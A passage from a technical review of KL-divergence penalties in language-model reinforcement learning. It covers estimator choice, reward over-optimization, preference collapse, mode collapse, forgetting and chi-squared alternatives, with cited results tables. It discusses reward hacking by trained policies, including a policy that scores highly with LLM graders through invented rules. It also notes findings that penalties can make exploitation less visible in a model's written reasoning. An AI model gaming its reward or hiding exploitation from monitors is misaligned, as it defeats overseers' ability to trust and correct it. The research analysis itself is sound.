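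*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence from a preference game. Its method, INPO, trains a policy against itself with an update of the same kind as magnetic mirror descent. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Results were worse without the penalty.

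This shows that the penalty can improve self-play, but there are two possible reasons. The penalty may have kept the policy away from errors in the preference signal, which is why Zhang and colleagues include it. It may also have reduced the circling that occurs when two unpenalized copies learn against each other, which would help even if the preferences were perfect. An ablation that only switches the penalty on and off can't separate these effects. Both benchmarks also use language models as graders, and the policy that invented rules shows how highly such a grader can score an exploitative policy.

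### When the code computes a different penalty

Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from how programmers implement the penalty. Nobody can calculate the KL divergence exactly, because that would require summing over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from the policy's own samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common implementations estimate the divergence correctly on average but push the policy in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

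For a sampled response y, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The two most common estimators are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

If the reference gives reply A 80% of the time and the policy splits evenly between A and B, K1 is −0.47 when the sample is A and 0.92 when it is B. K3 is 0.13 for A and 0.32 for B. Both average 0.22 nats, the correct divergence, but K3 varies less from sample to sample.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a change in the policy affects an estimator's average by changing both its value for each response and how often each response occurs. Putting the estimator in the loss accounts only for the first effect, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step. Subtracting the estimator from the reward accounts only for the second.

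For K1, the first effect averages to zero. Subtracting K1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting K1 in the loss gives a penalty that has no effect on average, whatever the value of β. An experimenter who put K1 in the loss might conclude that anchoring doesn't work, even though the policy was never effectively anchored.

GRPO puts K3 in the loss. For a single choice, such as one token, the average gradient is

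−Σ_y π(y) · ρ(y) · ∇log π(y) = −Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y)

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the reversed divergence, and it leads to a different end point. If B again earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0, the two penalties nearly agree at β = 0.5, where both lead the policy to give B about 65% of the time. At β = 0.1, the stated penalty leaves A with a probability of 0.02%, while the GRPO version leaves it with 7.8%. A developer who calculates the displacement from the formula for KL(π‖π_ref) would greatly underestimate the probability that A keeps under GRPO.

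The GRPO version also relies on rare samples. If the policy gives B 99% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no A in 92% of cases, and the penalty then pushes the policy very slightly further towards B. When A does appear, the penalty pushes the policy very strongly back towards it. The average push is correct for the reversed divergence, but a short training run may not come close to it.

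Shah and colleagues tested these versions by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Where the program puts it | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss (as in GRPO) | No | Stable |

The version with the correct gradient also gave better models, on mathematics and on college-level science questions outside the training subject. In a different setting, with training data from older versions of the policy, a KL penalty helped keep training stable. A program checked the answers in the mathematics runs, so those results concern stability and generalization and don't show whether a correct implementation protects better against a faulty reward.

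The choice of estimator probably doesn't explain the oldest negative result, because Gao and colleagues added their penalty to the reward, which gives the correct gradient with K1. The estimator could matter more for the judge study, where the penalty was in the loss. ARMOR's main runs used K3 in the loss, but Huang and colleagues got the same decline with an estimator based on the squared log-ratio, which gives the correct gradient for each token. The decline therefore seems real. Their explanation of it is less secure, because the penalty in the main runs was, on average, the reversed divergence, which penalizes a policy for dropping the reference's responses. The penalty may have failed because those responses had become too rare to appear in the samples.

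### Limiting the distance and improving the direction

If a KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, other changes should be able to improve the true reward at the same penalty strength. Ono and colleagues tested one such change. For each prompt, their algorithm samples eight responses, makes those that score above the group's average more likely, and makes the others less likely. An error in the reward model is most harmful when it puts a response on the wrong side of that average.

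To estimate how easily this could happen, their method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the response to the other side of the average. If that change is small, the method reduces the response's influence on the update or reverses it. The table shows how often the final policy beat a reference answer from the dataset, according to the gold model. Both trained versions include a KL penalty.

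| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | With the penalty | With the penalty and re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

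On the instruction tasks, training with only the penalty made both policies worse. Re-weighting helped most where penalty-only training had gone badly and made little difference where it had gone well. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 6.5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gain for Pythia 1B is much too large to be chance. When an unrelated model, Gemma-3-27B, was the judge, the win rate was still much higher with re-weighting (43.7%) than without it (13.3%).

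Correcting the reward model during training had almost as large an effect. When Ono and colleagues periodically refitted it to the policy's latest outputs, Pythia 1B's final win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%, though they ran this only once. Gao and colleagues had predicted that, under their curve and some simplifying assumptions, refitting the reward model k times would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. Refitting makes the reward model more accurate without limiting how far the policy can move.

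Even with re-weighting, the gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001, where the penalty barely limited how far the policy could move from the reference model. In these experiments, re-weighting improved the direction of the policy's movement, the penalty limited its distance, and the best results required both.

A tight limit on how far a policy can move from the reference can even worsen the direction in which it moves. People often prefer longer answers, so adding length is an easy way to win comparisons without moving far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

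Distance from the reference is also an unreliable measure of risk. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the policy only about 5.9 nats from the reference, while reinforcement learning moved it much further for a similar amount of improvement or over-optimization. Some changes to a policy add many nats without affecting the proxy or the true reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially, as in the extreme case of the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

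A safe distance from the reference model for one model may be wrong for another. On the same summarization task, Ono and colleagues selected a β of 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. They could do this because they had a gold model to grade the results. A developer without one needs another way to notice when the true reward starts to fall, and that information would also be enough to stop training early. Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal this, since 2026 work by the UK AI Security Institute and others found that a penalty can make exploitation less visible there.

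## When does the anchor preserve the reference model's flaws?

An anchor keeps a policy close to the reference model's flaws as well as its strengths. Because the penalized policy only reweights the reference's probabilities towards replies with higher rewards or win rates, a flaw can survive in three ways: a bad reply keeps some of its original probability, a good reply that the reference almost never gives stays rare, or the reference's probabilities determine how often the policy gives each of two equally good replies.

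The table shows one case of each, with two possible replies per case. The better reply earns 0.2 more in the first two rows, and both replies earn the same in the last.

| Reply | Share under the reference | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse reply that the reference often gives | 20% | 3.3% | less than one in a billion |
| Better reply that the reference almost never gives | one in a billion | seven in a billion | 33% |
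| Equally good reply that the reference gives less often | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Lowering β soon removes the bad reply, but the rare good reply needs a much weaker penalty, and no positive β changes the tie. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models with automatic checks, describes the same pattern, in which the usual penalty sharpens the reference's common responses and suppresses its rare ones. Training also can't reinforce a rare reply until that reply is sampled, and a million samples have only a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion reply.

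### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty biases a policy even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They want the policy to give each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. By this standard, if 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model asked to suggest one of the two should suggest coffee 70% of the time.

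Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap equals the preference odds, here 7 to 3. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of suggesting coffee are therefore 7/3 times the reference's. If the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time, the trained model suggests tea only 4.5% of the time; at 99%, tea falls to 0.4%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. The reference can also outweigh the majority preference. If it suggests tea 90% of the time, the trained model suggests coffee only 21% of the time.

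A weaker penalty doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.1, the model with the tea-leaning reference suggests coffee 99.8% of the time, so the tea drinkers lose out instead. With no penalty at all, the best policy always gives the response with the higher reward, even if people prefer it by only 51% to 49%. A β of about 0.28 would produce 70% coffee here, but another prompt would need a different value. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family leaves the bias in place. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the policy is still being trained toward a biased target.

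Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength 1. This makes the best policy proportional to exp(r), which is the logit formula with a uniform reference and β = 1. One of their two models, OPT-1.3B, produced gibberish under this change, as we would expect with a uniform reference over texts. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the average token of a text is under a model, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses whose reference probability was above a threshold, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. The reference then filters out unnatural text without setting the odds among natural responses.

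To measure the effect, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's relative preferences for the two responses. In the most favourable settings, the new method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, the divergence for Llama fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

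The formula establishes the bias, but these measurements are weaker evidence that minority opinions disappear in practice. In randomly sampled pairs, the reference model often gave one response nearly all the relative probability, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. Two long replies that both recommend coffee can differ enormously in probability, so a large mismatch doesn't have to reflect a difference of opinion. The Llama model trained with the new method at β = 1 also wrote replies more than twice as long as the ordinary model's and had lower entropy, although the method was meant to encourage variety.

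Matching preferences is also a better goal for tastes than for facts. If 30% of annotators prefer a wrong answer, users are not better off when the model gives it 30% of the time.

### Does the penalty cause collapse onto one kind of answer?

A mathematics problem may have several correct solutions, and an automatic check rewards them all equally. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training loses this variety because it optimizes the penalized objective correctly. In common settings, the policy that maximizes that objective puts most of its probability on a narrow set of responses.

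This happens because a small β magnifies small differences in reward, and because solutions with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, however uneven. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref‖π) also preserves the odds between equally rewarded solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues find that both directions tend to give concentrated target distributions when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards.

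*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the policy can't collapse, because the penalized optimum gives every action some probability if the reference does. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. At β = 0.01, if a response earns 0.2 less reward than its rival, its odds against that rival fall to about two billionths of what they were under the reference. The response still has nonzero probability, but the policy would almost never produce it.

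According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes the policy towards a single outcome, and the penalty opposes that push. This seems right when outcomes tie in reward. As in Moya and colleagues' example of correct answers and hacks, the penalty stops the policy from drifting away from the reference's odds, so it preserves whatever variety the reference had but doesn't add any.

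Other work emphasises the direction of the divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a policy can't match its target exactly, the usual direction favours concentrating on outputs likely to be valid over covering all the valid ones. In the experiments of *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual penalty led to a single style of solution, while the reversed penalty led to several. Both are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, which concerns the optimum, because a network may be unable to reach the optimum or may stop training before it does.

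### When votes can't separate bias from quality

The reference model's tendencies also matter when developers try to remove annotators' bias. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) built a dataset in which every reply ends with a signature whose first name suggests a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured woman-coded and black-coded names, then trained models on the resulting votes. Their method, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), estimates how much the annotators favour each kind of name and discounts their votes accordingly. The table gives the probability of each kind of name, using the version of the method that estimates a single bias for all annotators.

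| Model | Kind of name | Reference | Ordinary DPO | Bias-adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Woman-coded | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Black-coded | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Woman-coded | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Black-coded | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 |

Ferrara and colleagues cite the top row as a case where the model returned to about its reference's tilt, at 0.49, and not to parity. On its own, this figure is weak evidence, since 0.492 is closer to parity (0.5) than to the reference's 0.465. The other three rows are more informative, because in each the adjusted model is further from parity than its reference was. In all four rows, the adjusted model is slightly above its reference, on the side the annotators favoured. We would expect this if the method returned each model to its reference but left a little of the annotators'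 bias.

The stronger argument is mathematical. Suppose two replies differ only in the name. The log-odds that annotator k prefers the reply with the woman-coded name are a + θ_k, where a is the extra reward for that name and θ_k is the annotator's bias. If we add any number to a and subtract it from every θ_k, the predicted votes stay the same. We can therefore learn from the votes how annotators differ, but not whether a preference they share is a bias or a response to real quality.

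The votes alone do not determine a, so its value also depends on how the model is trained. Training starts at the reference, where a = 0, and in these experiments a stayed near zero because the bias parameter accounted for most of the shared preference. The two names therefore received almost equal rewards, and the model kept roughly the reference's odds between them.

Developers can choose a different rate. To move a policy from rate p to rate t, the reward for the name must change by

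c = β · [ log( t/(1−t) ) − log( p/(1−p) ) ]

At the β of 0.1 in these experiments, going from 0.465 to parity takes a change of only 0.014. Ferrara and colleagues tested such an offset on the small model after ordinary DPO had pushed its rates to 0.96 and 0.99. The calculated offset lowered them only to about 0.74 and 0.75. After calibration, the rates averaged 0.50 and 0.47 over three runs, with little change in the length or judged quality of the replies. This stage used no annotators.

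A signature has an obvious candidate for a fair rate, but many attributes, such as length, don't. Real annotators tended to prefer longer replies, and training the small model on their comparisons with ordinary DPO made its replies 96 tokens longer. The adjusted method removed about half of that increase. We can't tell from the votes whether that was too much or too little, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

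### A guarantee that depends on the reference

The preference game comes with a guarantee about how well a policy serves users who disagree, but the anchor limits what that guarantee is worth. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( −s·(u(x) − u(y)) ) )

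Here s is the steepness of preferences. The larger it is, the more reliably users choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is a property of the users, unrelated to the penalty strength.) The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility.

With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the preference-game solution is at most

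(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5, this is about 2.5, so the policy achieves at least 39% of the best average utility. No method can guarantee more if each user gives a single comparison and there are many possible responses. Votes show which response wins more often but not how much it matters to the people who chose it.

The proof uses the definition of the equilibrium. If both players must stay within a given divergence from the reference, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every policy within that limit, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy with very low utility couldn't win that often against the highest-utility policy, because s limits how far win rates can depart from differences in utility.

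Gölz and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds for a policy trained with a penalty, but only relative to policies no further from the reference. Suppose ordinary replies have an average utility of 0.1, and a reply that the reference almost never gives has a utility of 1. If a strong penalty keeps the policy at the reference, the policy fully satisfies the guarantee but gives users a tenth of the utility they could have had.

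Training on a fitted reward can produce a policy far worse than others equally close to the reference. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most users value reply C highly and reply A slightly, while a tiny minority values only reply B. Annotators nearly always see A or B next to C. Both usually lose, but B wins slightly more often because its few supporters reliably choose it over C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, even though A has much higher average utility.

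Without an anchor, this error would be harmless because the policy would choose C, which has the highest reward. But if the reference almost never gives C, a limit on divergence can keep the policy from choosing it, and the policy then gives B nearly all the time. The distortion in this example grows exponentially with s. Without the limit, the distortion of reward-based training is at most the square of the preference-game bound, or about 6.4 at s = 5.

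The example is a worst case, and it depends on annotators comparing replies very unlike those the reference model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-based training can do when annotators compare replies from the reference model itself.

### Old abilities and new ones

The penalty also preserves the reference's abilities, which is one reason to accept its flaws. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies how models lose abilities even when the set of training problems never changes. Under the version of GRPO they used, a problem that the model always solves gives no training signal, because all the sampled answers earn the same reward. Nothing directly protects that skill while the model trains on other problems. If the model later forgets the solution and every sampled answer is wrong, there is again no signal, and the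 model can't relearn it.

One study tracked success on each test problem to separate what the model gained from what it later lost. Training without a penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on mathematics from 23.7% to 34.4%. The average gain was 28.2 percentage points when each problem was measured at its best point during training, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end.

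Penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 affected programming and mathematics differently. In programming, the untrained models could already solve most test problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited further improvement. In mathematics, where the untrained models solved fewer problems, both penalties limited the gains, and the models still forgot more than they did with replay, a method that keeps training on correct answers from earlier in the run. At high learning rates, training without a penalty collapsed. Replay consistently prevented this, but the penalty didn't.

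A fixed reference does not reflect what the policy learned after training began. Suppose the reference solves a problem 5% of the time, and the policy improves to 60% and then falls back to 30%. The fall usually brings the policy closer to the reference, which reduces the penalty. Replay favours past successes regardless of their source, so it resembles a penalty that applies only to correct responses.

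### Does dropping the penalty free the policy?

A policy that learns from its own samples tends to stay near its starting point even without a KL penalty, so setting β to zero, as many developers of reasoning models have done, may not solve all these problems. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised training, in which a model imitates answers supplied from outside. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a simulated robot task. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from their starting point and kept more of their earlier abilities.

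Shenfeld and colleagues then trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many solutions were equally good. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognizing clothing. A quadratic function of the divergence KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For language models it explained 71%, and they attribute the looser fit to noisy measurements. When they chose the supervised labels to minimize the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how far the model moves from its starting point than on the training algorithm.

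They also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges to the closest policy that solves the task. If closeness is measured by KL(π‖π₀), that policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the relative odds of its correct answers unchanged. A policy trained with an explicit penalty approaches the same limit as β falls to zero. Dropping the penalty should therefore eliminate bad replies that the reward identifies, but it need not change the starting model's relative odds among equally rewarded replies, and it doesn't help training find good replies that the model never samples.

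This implicit anchor is looser than an explicit one. The main comparison is with supervised training, and a policy can stay closer to the reference than a supervised model does and still move far from it. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, the policy moved far enough for the true reward to fall. A developer who drops the penalty can therefore lose some protection against reward exploitation while keeping some of the reference's flaws.

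Researchers have disputed since 2025 how much such training can change. One side, which Shen and colleagues associate with a 2025 paper by Yue and co-authors, holds that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find. The evidence is that trained models often do better than the base model on a single attempt but worse when both get many attempts, a decline that *The Choice of Divergence* calls frequent. The other side holds that training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

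Shen and colleagues found both results in the same set of experiments, none of which used a KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Task and model | Base, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Base, 64 attempts | Trained, 64 attempts | Trained with replay, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |
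| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 | 66.7 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

In all six mathematics and programming settings, training raised the single-attempt score but lowered the score over 64 attempts. Replay recovered most of that loss but didn't raise the score above the base model's in any setting. Training used no explicit penalty, so a penalty can't have caused this narrowing.

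The results on both kinds of puzzle suggest the opposite, but the logic puzzles are weaker evidence. In these, the model has to work out which people always lie and which always tell the truth. With three people, there are only eight possible answers, so 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one, and a higher score over 64 attempts doesn't show much new ability. The letter puzzles, in which three letters stand for different digits, have 720 possible answers, so the rise from 22.4% to 59.4% with replay is better evidence of a wider range.

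Even that rise doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have produced. A solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts appears in only 6% of sets of 64 samples. If training raises its probability to 10%, it appears in 99.9% of them. The model's range has grown by this measure, but the formula for a single learner would describe the same change as a tilt of the reference. The distinction matters little in practice to a user who will never draw a thousand samples, but for a developer it affects whether training can find the solution at all.

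These models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what longer training could achieve with much larger models. But they show that removing the penalty is not enough to make a policy explore beyond its starting point, and that the outcome depends on the task and on whether training retains the rare successes it finds.

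## Can the anchor be built to protect without preserving flaws?

When the chatbot could add sources to its answers, the ordinary penalty held back both accurate and invented citations. A better anchor would need more information, such as a check on the answers, an estimate of the reward's error or a reference with fewer flaws. Some proposed redesigns use such information. Others only change which departures from the reference are heavily penalized, which helps if exploits and improvements tend to depart from it in different ways.

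### Which departures each distance punishes

Papers on this subject call the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the arguments to give KL(π_ref‖π), so, confusingly, it is the "reversed" divergence of the earlier sections. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1

Suppose the reference gives reply A 80% of the time, B 19.9% and C 0.1%. One policy almost stops giving B and gives A instead. Another starts giving C often and gives A less often.

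| Change from the reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| B falls from 19.9% to 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| C rises from 0.1% to 20% | 0.89 | 0.22 | 39.7 |

Forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for losing replies that the reference often gives, while chi-squared penalizes it very heavily for adopting replies that the reference rarely gives. If exploits are mostly these rare replies, chi-squared should protect better.

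*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds half the chi-squared divergence to the usual reverse KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, reverse KL alone lets a reply become up to about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference. The combined penalty limits the increase to roughly 11 times. If C earns a reward of 1 and the other replies earn 0, the policy produces C 96% of the time under reverse KL alone and 0.9% of the time under the combined penalty.

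That is good protection if C exploits the reward. But if C is the best answer, users see it in fewer than 1% of replies, and β would have to fall to about 0.002 before they saw it half the time. The new distance is no better than the old one at distinguishing these two cases.

### Chi-squared and the error of a reward model

The better argument for chi-squared is that it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. Let e(y) be the error in the score of reply y, and let ε be its root-mean-square size over the reference's replies. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

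E_π|e(y)| ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref))

In the table, almost dropping B can raise the average error to at most 1.12ε, and adopting C can raise it to at most 6.4ε. KL gives no such limit. In the earlier example of a reply with a probability of 10⁻¹² and a mistaken score of one million, the exploiting policy was only 0.02 nats from the reference, but its chi-squared divergence was one million. Since ε is 1 there, the inequality limits the average error to 1,000, which is the amount the exploit gained.

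Huang and colleagues build this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace β times the logarithm of π/π_ref with β times the sum of that ratio and its logarithm. They prove that, with n comparisons of replies drawn from the reference, the trained policy's reward falls short of any other policy's by at most a multiple of √(C/n), where C is one plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The method can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might choose.

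Huang and colleagues' main example has one safe reply, worth 0.5, which the reference gives half the time. Two rare replies are worth 1 and 0, and all other replies are worth 0. If each rare reply has a probability of 1 in 2,000, there is about a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither, and the reward model may then get the two backwards. If it does, at β = 0.032 DPO gives the worthless rare reply more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.8% of the time and the safe reply 99%. A stronger penalty helps DPO here, raising the safe reply to 94% at β = 0.15, but they also construct a harder example in which DPO fails at every β.

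χPO would give the excellent rare reply just as seldom if the reward model had guessed correctly. It gains by declining to bet on replies that the data say little about. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the comparisons reflect it, so it doesn't cover annotators who never check sources. The best β depends on C, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data. A choice that needs no knowledge of C weakens the bound to a multiple of C/√n.

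The guarantee doesn't carry over to preference games. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can compete with every policy the data cover well when preferences may be cyclic. A self-play version of χPO has a guarantee, but only if the data cover more than one good policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, bring in an estimate of how good the proxy reward is. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the reference's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations under the reference. They prove that

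true gain ≥ (1/c) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ]

Suppose a policy raises the proxy by 0.9 at a chi-squared divergence of 1. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If it is 0.4, the bound doesn't guarantee any rise. A developer could estimate this correlation by having careful graders score a sample of the reference's replies, then use a weaker penalty when the proxy agrees closely with their scores.

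In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, with standard deviations between runs of 0.27 and 0.07 respectively. Using either penalty made far more difference than the choice between them. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers can't ordinarily do.

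In longer tasks, what the penalty covered mattered more. In one simulation, a policy gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A KL penalty on each action left the true reward at −73,400, no better than the reference's −72,600. Each slightly smaller dose is close to the reference dose, but together the smaller doses push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the distribution of situations and actions over the whole task raised the true reward to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. These penalties require an extra network to estimate how often each policy reaches a given situation. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt but differ for agents that take many steps.

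### Other distances in a preference game

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares these distances in self-play on preferences. Their method can add any penalty to an existing self-play loss. They prove that the method converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty if the penalty curves strongly enough and each update uses fresh samples from the current policy.

The table shows their results for Mistral-7B after three rounds of training, with a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2.0 and is corrected for length. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's replies to the same prompt overlap, so a lower number means more variety.

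| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The version without a penalty still did poorly with more rounds, and its best result in nine rounds was 29.2%. Reverse KL gave the most varied replies, which fits the earlier argument that the penalty keeps whatever variety the reference has.

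Strengthening the forward KL penalty made replies shorter but lowered the uncorrected win rate, while strengthening reverse KL raised both length and win rate. Tang and colleagues therefore combined the two penalties for Mistral. They suspect forward KL lowered the win rate because it breaks the curvature condition in their proof. On LLaMA-8B, forward KL shortened replies only slightly, and reverse KL alone worked better.

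Chi-squared, the distance with the strongest theoretical support, produced the smallest gain here. Its theory covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons, while this method keeps collecting new ones from its preference model. The mixture of forward and reverse KL did best partly because the researchers tuned it for a benchmark that corrects for length. The judgement that extra length was a flaw came from the benchmark and could not have come from either distance.

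### Anchoring only the correct answers

A penalty on the whole policy also applies where the reward is reliable. *GARDO* notes that following the proxy does no harm when it ranks two samples the same way as the true reward, and therefore argues for a selective penalty. The developer then needs a way to tell which samples need the penalty.

CoKL, a method from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses an automatic check. Let Z be the share of a policy's answers that pass the check, and write π⁺ and π⁻ for the policy's distributions over passing and failing answers. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

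KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(Z_ref‖Z) + Z_ref · KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) · KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻)

The first part, the divergence between the policy's and the reference's pass-or-fail distributions, pulls the policy's accuracy towards the reference's. The last part keeps the policy's distribution over wrong answers close to the reference's. CoKL drops both and penalizes only KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), which keeps the relative odds among correct answers close to those in the reference.

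The paper proves that the best policy under CoKL always answers correctly and keeps the reference's odds among correct answers. With forward or reverse KL on the whole policy, the optimum falls short of full accuracy whenever the reference is imperfect. If a correct answer earns 1 and the reference is right with probability q, the best accuracy under reverse KL has odds of e^(1/β) · q/(1−q), as in the one-learner formula. Under forward KL, it is

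Z = ½ · [ 1 − β + √( (1−β)² + 4βq ) ]

| Reference's accuracy | β | Best accuracy, reverse KL | Best accuracy, forward KL | Best accuracy, CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% | 100% |
| 5% | 1 | 12.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 90.6% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, the shortfall is therefore tiny under reverse KL but substantial under forward KL. This difference matters because the common GRPO implementation follows the forward KL gradient on average for a single choice.

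In the experiments, Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. The reference was the mathematics-trained model, and CoKL applied its penalty to mathematics prompts. In the table, 100 for mathematics means the model kept all its earlier skill, and 0 means it forgot as much as it did without a penalty. For chat, 100 means the model improved as much as it did without a penalty, and 0 means it did not improve.

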